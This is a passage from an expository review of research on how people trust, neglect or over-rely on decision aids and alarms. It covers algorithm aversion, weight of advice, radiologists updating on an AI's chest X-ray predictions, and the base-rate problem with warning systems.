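Dzindolet and colleagues got a different result when students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Each group of students knew how often its aid was right, which was 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. The students erred on 27 percent of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13 percent of those where it was right. The researchers concluded that misuse was now more common than disuse, and attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking carefully oneself.

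But a reliable aid gives correct advice much more often than wrong advice, so even a low rate of rejecting correct advice can produce most of the errors. The table shows what would happen if the same two error rates applied to each aid.

| Aid's reliability | Omission errors per 100 slides | Commission errors per 100 slides | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8 | 10.8 | 81.4% |
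| 75% | 9.8 | 6.8 | 83.5% |
| 90% | 11.7 | 2.7 | 85.6% |

Omission errors outnumber commission errors once the aid's reliability exceeds 67.5 percent. With the aid that is 90 percent reliable, the students would make more than four times as many omission errors as commission errors, and they would do better if they followed all of its advice.

These totals are rough because the researchers pooled the two rates over all three groups. The rates for the 90 percent aid alone may differ, although students with more reliable aids did not rely on them more. The researchers also calculated each rate as one minus the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, not as the percentage of decisions that were wrong. That area measures how well a person separates slides with a soldier from slides without one.

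The two groups of experiments also differed in what the researchers scored, so comparing them cannot show that timing alone turns misuse into disuse. The researchers scored the students' decisions on every slide when the advice came first, but only a single choice about payment when it came last. A student could accept plenty of advice slide by slide and still choose to be paid for her own answers.

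### Algorithm aversion

Randomly varying whether people see an aid's errors is a stronger test of how those errors affect trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did this in four of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had performed relative to their classmates, on a percentile scale. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the true results, a second made 15 predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

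The model was clearly better than people, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for people's. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same happened in the other four studies, including two in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

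Dietvorst and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion. Their finding is about people who have seen an algorithm err, although the name can suggest a general dislike of algorithms.

The model was also often wrong. In the first study, it would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means it came within five percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. At that rate, someone who saw 15 predictions would have seen about 12 misses, so it was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. However, participants' own predictions would have earned only $1.38, and seeing those barely changed their confidence in themselves. The table gives the average confidence ratings from the first study, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

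| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's predictions lowered people's confidence in it to about the level of their confidence in themselves. People generally chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in themselves, and most of those who were equally confident in both chose their own predictions.

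Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) suggest that people forgive themselves and not the model because they expect humans to learn from their mistakes and assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot. In seven preregistered studies, they found that this belief helps to explain why consumers avoid algorithmic advice, and that emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduces the avoidance. People are right to assume that a fixed statistical model, like the one in the business-school study, will not improve during the experiment, but wrong to expect that the human will improve enough to overtake it.

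### Trust in the aid against confidence in oneself

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators of a simulated industrial process based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that this perceived competence matters only in comparison with how competent people think they are themselves. Making an aid more reliable will not increase its use until people believe it is better than they are. Since people tend to overestimate their own abilities, an aid may have to be much better than they are before they believe it is better at all.

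Their argument draws on experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s. Participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, for two hours a day over three days. They could control the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave them to the automation, and one subsystem failed periodically. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. Their use of the automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own.

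The failures had surprisingly little effect on what people did. Participants seldom switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control during the session, even after a failure. The researcher Muir had predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly as the system worked properly again. But a fall in trust may not change behaviour if the person still thinks the aid is better than she is, or if she has settled into a routine.

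Self-confidence can also change while trust in the aid stays the same. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues showed 206 people both the model's predictions and their own, and varied the rule for paying them. Some earned a dollar for each prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within five, as another group had to. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 3.20 under this looser rule and 2.67 under the stricter ones, but confidence in the model was about the same (2.84 under the looser rule and 2.73 under the stricter ones). The looser rule made the task feel easier but did not make people better forecasters than the model. Even so, people paid under it were less likely to choose the model, though the difference from the five-percentile group was only borderline.

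The same logic may explain why professionals can be harder to persuade than lay people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 national-security professionals who regularly make forecasts with 301 lay people. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice, which reduced their accuracy.

### Mistakes that anyone can see

Some errors damage trust more than others. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) followed 75 people through 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial, they tried to pick out an image they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from the aid, and then answered again. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

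A simple calculation shows how this imbalance could work against a good aid. Suppose that each success adds one unit of trust and each failure removes $k$ units. For an aid with reliability $p$, the average change per recommendation is

$$p-k(1-p)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below $k/(k+1)$. If a failure removes four times as much trust as a success adds, then trust will tend to fall for any aid that is right less than 80 percent of the time, even if its user is right only 60 percent of the time. Real trust surely does not change in such even steps, and the figure of four is invented, but any large imbalance has the same tendency.

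Failures on easy cases seem to damage trust the most. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Two of their four experiments compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Blatant mistakes made people avoid the aid more, whether it was a predictive model in an estimation task or a large language model in a reasoning task. Another experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too.

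Users have some reason to judge an aid by easy cases, because those are the only ones where they can be sure it is wrong. If a colleague misses an obvious fracture, a doctor can reasonably doubt the colleague's reading of subtle ones. This inference is much less safe for a program, which may fail on images that people find easy and do well on images that they find hard. A user could then lose trust in an aid because of a few strange errors, even though it is more accurate than she is overall. But if those errors are easy to recognise, she can override them and follow the rest of the advice.

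Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that people avoid another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoid an algorithm that makes the same one. People may therefore be mainly lenient with themselves rather than especially harsh on machines. A study by Dietvorst and colleagues is consistent with this. Its 354 participants chose between the model and another person, and those who had seen only that person's predictions had less confidence in them than those who had seen no predictions (2.79 versus 3.11). Seeing the errors in their own predictions did not reliably change people's confidence in them.

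### Algorithm appreciation

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Half were told the estimate came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. It was actually the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the true weight was 164 pounds. On average, people moved 45 percent of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also found it in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers they asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

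This fits much of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control groups of those studies, who had seen no predictions, chose the model more often than they chose themselves or another person. Participants turned away from the model only if they had watched it perform.

Participants in the two lines of research also had different tasks. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, while most of the aversion studies compared an algorithm with the participant's own judgement. Suppose a woman gives an algorithm's estimate 45 percent of the weight and her own the rest, but would give another person's estimate only 30 percent. In an advice experiment, she shows algorithm appreciation. If she had to bet everything on one estimate, she would presumably choose her own and so seem averse to the algorithm. Logg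 and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

Seeing errors may matter less when people can combine the advice with their own view. Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, note that few advice experiments give people enough information to realise that a good algorithm is imperfect. They designed a preregistered study to create the best conditions for aversion, and still found algorithm appreciation. This suggests that people don't always turn against an algorithm once they know it errs.

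### Physicians who kept following a wrong aid

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found people who kept following an aid even though the results contradicted it. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a fictional disease with a new drug. Each saw 60 patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

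The classification was worthless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug equally effective for both groups | Drug ineffective for both groups |
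|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The aid never made an obvious mistake, which is probably one reason the physicians did not turn against it. If a "highly sensitive" patient fails to recover, the label may still be right, because it implies only a better chance of recovery. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

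Comparing only the number of recoveries in each group would have misled a physician in the first experiment. The physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so, judging by the average figures, about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Their own treatment choices made the classification look accurate. This explanation does not work for the second experiment, where about 21 patients recovered in each group. However, the physicians there would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and only about 8 in the other, and they may have remembered the number of successes without allowing for how many patients they had treated.

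The physicians also had little reason to trust their own judgment instead. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the classification was experimental. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the classification could have been sensible given that ignorance, but argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries more closely. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did.

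### What tips people one way or the other

The evidence best fits the view that a person's reaction to an aid depends on whether she notices its errors and thinks she could do better. Participants in the aversion studies saw every error and had their own opinion they could use instead, whereas the physicians saw no clear errors and had no relevant experience. Neither condition guarantees rejection, as the orange-juice plant and the study by Schultze and Darrah show, but together they make it more likely.

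Workload affects the first condition. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people did two tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. They relied on the automation too much when its reliability was constant, even at 56 percent, but appropriately when its reliability alternated between 56 and 88 percent every ten minutes. People who had only the monitoring task did not rely on the automation too much. A busy person may therefore keep trusting a poor aid because she has no time to catch its errors, while someone with time to check may become too suspicious of a good one.

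The effect of high stakes is less clear. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that soldiers in combat may reject good aids because they will work hard on the task themselves, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. But they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. They did not vary the stakes, so they could not test either prediction.

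### Aids that sometimes give no advice

If visible errors damage trust, an obvious remedy is for the aid to abstain, or give no advice, when it is likely to be wrong. But abstaining could also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment on personal-finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision. Others received it on only some decisions, and the researchers told them that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose the abstentions at random, so the advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

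When the aid abstained on some cases, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of its remaining advice, while those who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. In an exploratory analysis, the first group also accepted more of the advice that would have improved their decisions, and their accuracy rose.

When the AI advised on every decision, the self-described experts accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on. The advice was always appropriate and they received no feedback, so a visible error cannot explain the decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own opinion, which is reduced when the AI sometimes abstains. They varied abstention, not effort, so the evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for the effect. Another possible explanation is that confident people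 treat disagreement as a sign that the aid is wrong. Without feedback to correct them, they would see each piece of good advice that contradicted them as another mistake.

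## How people weigh advice against their own judgement

People can fail to act on good advice without distrusting the aid that gives it. A doctor may think well of a program and become more worried about a patient when it recommends treatment, but not worried enough to treat, so she makes the same decision as if she had ignored the program.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists first measured this kind of partial acceptance with advice from other people. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate, and then give a final answer. Weight of advice is the distance they move, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

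$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person kept her own estimate, a weight of 1 means she adopted the adviser's, and a weight of 0.5 means she averaged the two.

In an example from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), a person guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees an adviser's guess of 1830. If she settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so her error falls from 36 years to 16. Averaging the two guesses would have cut it to less than two years.

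*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies in which people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv later measured an average weight on advice of 0.27 among 30 students who estimated the dates of 15 historical events and earned a bonus for accuracy. The advice came from other students who were about as accurate, so the students' own estimates did not deserve more weight. The best weight, calculated with hindsight, averaged 0.44. Few answers were close to the average, however. The students gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58 percent of their answers, and about 0.7 or more in 22 percent.

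This reduced the students' accuracy surprisingly little. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, and adding 0.17 to the weight they gave the advice on every answer would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6 percent. When two estimates are equally good, most ways of combining them capture most of the benefit. If both have an error variance of 1 and the errors are independent and average zero, equal weighting reduces the variance to 0.5, and a weight of 0.27 reduces it to 0.61.

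The same habit increases error much more when the adviser is better than the person, as a reliable aid often is. If the person's error variance is 4 and the aid's is 1, she should give the aid a weight of 0.8, which reduces the variance of her final estimate to 0.8. A weight of 0.27 leaves it at 2.2, more than twice what she would get by copying the aid. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that even equal weighting gives too little weight to a more accurate adviser.

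The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the person's own estimate. In a second experiment by Yaniv, with 48 people, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to distant advice. The other half showed no such decline. Giving distant advice less weight makes sense for someone who is usually nearly right, because an estimate far from hers is probably wrong. But when she has made a large error, good advice will also be far from her estimate, so she will give little weight to the advice that would correct it.

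### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv suggests that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. More knowledgeable people can think of more reasons, which fits the finding that the better-informed half of the 30 students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the others gave it 0.33.

Yaniv considers two other explanations less likely: that people overrate themselves, and that they feel committed to an answer once they have given it. A general tendency to overrate oneself would not explain why people who know less take more advice, and participants had little reason to defend their first answers, which they gave in private and did not have to justify. These arguments do not rule out either explanation. Someone can, for example, overrate herself and still notice when she knows little about a subject.

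Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people use others' estimates in a largely unbiased way if they see them before forming an opinion. This fits Yaniv's explanation, because people without an opinion have no reasons for one, but it fits equally well with the explanation that people are committed to opinions they have already formed. They also note that people who receive several opinions give them about the same total weight whether there are two or eight. This could be a particular problem with aids that pool many people's judgements.

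Access to reasons is probably not the whole explanation. Logg and colleagues had people guess someone's weight from a photograph. Participants moved further towards the same estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, although they saw no reasons in either case. They presumably also considered the source's expertise.

Another thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that discounting advice may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting people too much can have very bad consequences. The habit is harder to justify with an aid whose reliability is known and which is not designed to mislead its user.

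### When a small shift changes nothing

A person who moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards a better one gets at least some benefit from it. If she gives advice equally little weight in a yes-or-no decision, she may not benefit at all, because her answer may stay the same.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a patient has a disease, and she treats patients when the chance is above 50 percent. Her decision aid, which is right about 90 percent of sick patients and 90 percent of healthy ones, recommends treatment. Sick patients are nine times as likely as healthy ones to get this recommendation, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If the aid's evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply her odds that the patient is sick by 9. This raises them from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69 percent, so she should treat the patient.

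Now suppose she gives the aid's evidence a weight of 0.3. She multiplies her odds by only $9^{0.3}$, or about 1.9, and her belief rises to 33 percent, which is not enough for her to treat. If the patient is sick, she has made an omission error. Any weight below 0.63 would have led to the same decision.

If she gave the aid's recommendation full weight, it would change her mind about any patient whose risk she had put between 10 and 50 percent. With a weight of 0.3, it changes her mind only if she had put the risk above 34 percent. She therefore follows the advice when she was already nearly convinced and rejects it when it would be more informative. The harm also depends on the threshold. If she treated patients at 30 percent, because a missed disease is much worse than a needless treatment, an estimate of 33 percent would be enough for her to treat.

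Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a general version of this calculation to study radiologists. If $q$ is the radiologist's probability before the advice and $p$ is her probability after it, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\cdot\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the advice})+d\cdot\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition, so $b$ is the weight on the aid's evidence and $d$ is the weight on her own. Both weights are 1 for someone who combines independent evidence correctly. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when $b$ is smaller than $d$, and automation bias when $b$ is larger. The doctor with a weight of 0.3 has $b=0.3$ and $d=1$.

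### Why neglect wastes advice but double counting can do harm

If a person weighs her own evidence correctly but gives the aid's evidence too little weight, the aid cannot make her decisions worse on average. Her belief moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If it crosses the threshold for treatment, the correct belief would have crossed it too. The evidence therefore supports every change she makes, though some changes will turn out to be wrong because good evidence can mislead.

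If she gives the advice too much weight, her belief may overshoot and lead to harm. A likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a 20 percent belief to 43 percent. With a weight of 1.5, her belief rises to 57 percent, and she treats a patient she should not have treated.

A radiologist can also change her judgement in the wrong direction if she treats an aid's prediction as independent evidence. Both use the same X-ray, so the prediction partly repeats what she has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect. Amin and colleagues used a model to show how it leads people to count evidence twice. It can also make them misread what a prediction means.

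For example, suppose 15 percent of patients have a lung condition, and the aid puts one patient's risk at 30 percent. By itself, that prediction is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A radiologist who had estimated the risk at 20 percent, and who treats the prediction as independent evidence, will raise her estimate to 38 percent.

But suppose her 20 percent came from a faint shadow that the aid can also detect. Of 100 patients with such a shadow, 20 have the condition, and the aid usually gives those 20 a risk much higher than 30 percent. It gives a figure near 30 percent to 4 of the sick patients and 24 of the 80 healthy ones. Only 4 of these 28 patients are sick, so she should have lowered her estimate to 14 percent, but she raised it.

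### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested how 227 professional radiologists combined an aid's predictions with their own readings of chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each case, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests. The main results concern two broad conditions: airspace opacity, which is a cloudy area in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

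The aid was CheXpert, an image model that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each condition. The researchers used a two-by-two design, varying whether radiologists saw the aid's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, which was the only information the aid used.

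To learn how much the advice changed a radiologist's belief, the researchers needed that radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the advice. They therefore had 33 radiologists assess 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the aid and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

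The radiologists had good reason to take the aid seriously. Before they began, they saw figures on its performance and 50 sample predictions. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent called it inaccurate. Judged against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, the aid was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

Seeing the aid's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the aid's by about 18 percent. But their probabilities got no closer to the panel's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is certainty in the wrong answer, their average error was about 0.23 with or without the aid. Clinical history reduced the error by 4 percent, so the radiologists could benefit from additional information.

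The average combines gains and losses that nearly cancel out. The aid improved the radiologists' assessments when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain themselves, and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. The aid would not worsen assessments in any of these groups of cases if people combined all the evidence correctly, or if their only mistake was giving the aid too little weight.

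### How much weight the radiologists gave the aid

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights under different assumptions about how the radiologists treated shared evidence. The best fit came from assuming that the radiologists treated the aid's evidence as independent of their own. Under that assumption, $b$ is 0.26 and $d$ is 0.88, which is clear automation neglect. With these weights, the doctor in the earlier example would raise her estimate from 20 percent to about 34 percent after a recommendation that should have raised it to 69 percent.

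This version also reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. When the aid put the risk between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. A version with neglect alone predicts a change in the wrong direction.

The researchers then divided the radiologists' unaided assessments into three groups by what would happen if someone treated the aid's evidence as independent. The table shows how the aid changed the average error in each group, and how the error would have changed if the radiologists had updated correctly. Negative numbers are improvements.

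| Effect of treating the aid's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, evidence not exaggerated | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, evidence exaggerated | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by group size, the actual changes in error add up to almost nothing (+0.002). Correct updating would have reduced the error by about 0.077, or roughly a third. Training could achieve at most that reduction, because the benchmark relies on a statistical model of how the aid's predictions relate to each radiologist's own, and nobody could work that out by intuition.

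Giving the aid more weight would not have helped the radiologists in every case. The estimate of 0.26 applies to the aid's evidence taken by itself, and some of that evidence repeats what the radiologist already knows, so even an ideal radiologist would discount it somewhat. When the radiologists moved in the wrong direction, a larger weight would have moved them further that way. Automation neglect may therefore have limited the damage from double counting, though it wasted good advice in other cases. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues consider giving some cases to the aid alone and others to an unaided radiologist.

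The size of the neglect is also uncertain. The estimates of 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$ use the radiologists' unaided probabilities as reported. When the researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often the panel judged the conditions to be present, $b$ rose to 0.60 and $d$ fell to 0.64. The two weights are then almost equal, so little automation neglect remains. The evidence that radiologists treated the aid's predictions as independent is more robust, because the version of the model that assumes this still fitted best after the adjustment.

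Results also varied between individual radiologists, and about 48 percent improved with the aid. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic view of their own accuracy. That makes sense, because people need to know how accurate their own judgement is to weigh advice against it properly.

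### How far the radiology results extend

Most of the conditions in the experiment have no definitive test, so "accurate" means close to the panel's opinion. The claim that the aid was better than most radiologists depends a good deal on the choice of panel. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' average opinion as the standard, the aid ranked only between the 43rd and 48th percentiles. The finding that the aid did not help much on average is more secure. Across the alternative standards, its effect on the average error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019.

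The aid's probabilities may have been part of the problem. In the part of the experiment where radiologists saw each patient once, its predictions averaged about 31 percent, but the panel judged the two main conditions present only about 15 percent of the time. A radiologist who took a mid-range prediction literally would have overestimated the chance that the condition was present.

CheXpert also dates from 2019, and the main results cover only two conditions. A newer model might make fewer uncertain predictions, the kind that did harm. The experiment also gave radiologists little time to get used to the aid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Reliance can therefore change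 a great deal with experience, though these figures do not show whether the additional agreement was correct.

### Does the formula describe other people?

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found automation neglect in a very different task, but the log-odds formula described it poorly. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An aid then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

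The aid judged 76 percent of the photographs correctly. The participants judged 62 percent correctly on their own and 66 percent after seeing its advice, so they gained less than a third of what they would have gained by copying it. At the end, they estimated on average that the aid was right about two-thirds of the time, so they did not think badly of it. Yet they left their probability unchanged in 79 percent of cases, including many where the aid agreed with them. Fitting the formula to their answers gives a weight of 0.51 for the aid's evidence and 0.78 for their own.

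These averages combine participants who gave the aid too little weight with others who gave it too much. Some participants thought the person was probably under 21 but saw a 40 to 50 percent chance that the person was 21 or older. When the aid disagreed with them, they raised that probability by only about 8 points. Given how often the aid was right, and assuming its evidence was independent of theirs, they should have raised it by about 24 points. Participants who were nearly certain that the person was under 21 raised their average probability from 2.5 to 32 percent, but the same calculation supported a rise to only about 7 percent.

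Participants may have been wise to shift so much. People who are right only 62 percent of the time should seldom be 97.5 percent certain, and the aid's disagreement may have reminded them of this. The large shift also seems to conflict with Yaniv's finding that people give distant advice less weight, but a label such as "More likely Over 21" contains no number that participants could dismiss as too far from their own.

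Kovach and colleagues found that two simpler rules fitted the average answers better. Under the first rule, people move a fixed share of the way towards a probability that the label suggests to them. The best-fitting shares were 30 percent after "over" and 23 percent after "under", close to the 0.27 that Yaniv measured with historical dates. Under the second rule, people keep their probability if it is already on the aid's side of 50 percent, and otherwise move part of the way towards 50 percent. Someone who followed the second rule exactly would adjust her probability after every disagreement but never change her decision, because she would never cross 50 percent. The participants must sometimes have changed their decisions, because their accuracy rose.

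Half the participants also learned how accurate the aid was, overall and for each age group. Their final answers were no more accurate than those of the other half.

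## Why people ignore alarms that are right

Some decision aids stay silent until they detect a problem. Smoke detectors, collision warnings and the alerts doctors see when they prescribe a risky combination of drugs all work this way. Their silence is also advice to carry on as before. Users therefore get two kinds of advice, and one may be much better than the other.

### Compliance and reliance

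Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people trust an alarm's warnings and its silence separately, an idea he developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on when it is silent. (Elsewhere in the literature, "reliance" means following any advice.) Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it goes off is compliance, and staying when it doesn't is reliance.

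An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). On Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond more slowly or stop responding, and make omission errors when an alarm is true. Misses reduce reliance, so people keep checking for problems themselves, which takes attention away from their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this account with 32 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target, and they pressed a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it left the safe range in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in only 48 of the 80 trials. These last two groups knew which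 kind of error to expect.

| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| Students agreed with true alarms | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with false alarms | 35% | – |
| Students agreed with correct silences | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with misses | – | 5% |

By these figures, the average student with the first alarm rejected about 3 of the 40 true alarms and followed about 11 of the 32 false ones. The average student with the second alarm rejected no true alarms and overlooked fewer than 2 of the 32 failures it missed, but pressed the key about 7 times when it was correctly silent. Both alarms were 60 percent reliable, but students with the first alarm, which gave false alarms, detected failures less accurately than students with the second alarm or no aid.

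False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, which is unexpected given Meyer's distinction. The first alarm never missed a failure, so students using it could safely ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even in trials with no failures and no alarms, they tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they were still watching the gauge.

### Why an accurate alarm can usually be wrong

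If a problem is rare, even a good alarm for it will be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease. An alarm sounds for 95 percent of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 percent of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, 100 are sick, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients. So only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are true.

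In general, if $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of cases with the problem, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true}=\frac{b\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{b\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-b)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The same alarm would be right half the time in a clinic where 5 percent of patients had the disease. Where only 1 percent have it, the alarm would need a specificity of about 99 percent, up from 95, to be right as often.

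"Reliable" is therefore ambiguous for such an aid. The alarm is right for 9,500 of the 10,000 patients, so its overall reliability is 95 percent. But it is right only 16 percent of the time when it sounds, and 99.95 percent of the time when it is silent. A broken alarm that never sounded would have an overall reliability of 99 percent. A doctor deciding whether to respond to an alarm needs the 16 percent figure, and she can learn almost nothing about it from the overall reliability.

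If she ignored every alarm, she would make the right decision for 99 percent of patients, compared with only 95 percent if she treated every patient the alarm identified. Ignoring the alarm can therefore be reasonable, but it leaves 95 correctly identified sick patients untreated. Because there are about five false alarms for each true one, ignoring them stops being reasonable once a missed disease is more than about five times as bad as a needless treatment.

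As with other aids, following a random share of the advice is a poor compromise. Suppose a needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and a missed disease counts as ten. Treating all 590 patients with alarms then causes 495 units of harm, and treating none causes 950. Treating a random 16 percent, to match the share of alarms that are true, causes about 880.

She can usually also check an alarm before deciding. She would find one sick patient for every six alarms she checked, so checking is well worth doing if it takes a minute but perhaps not if it takes an hour.

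Designers often make the problem worse by choosing to accept more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that designers typically set alarms to sound on weak evidence because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions, well over half of the alarms may be false.

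### The cry-wolf effect

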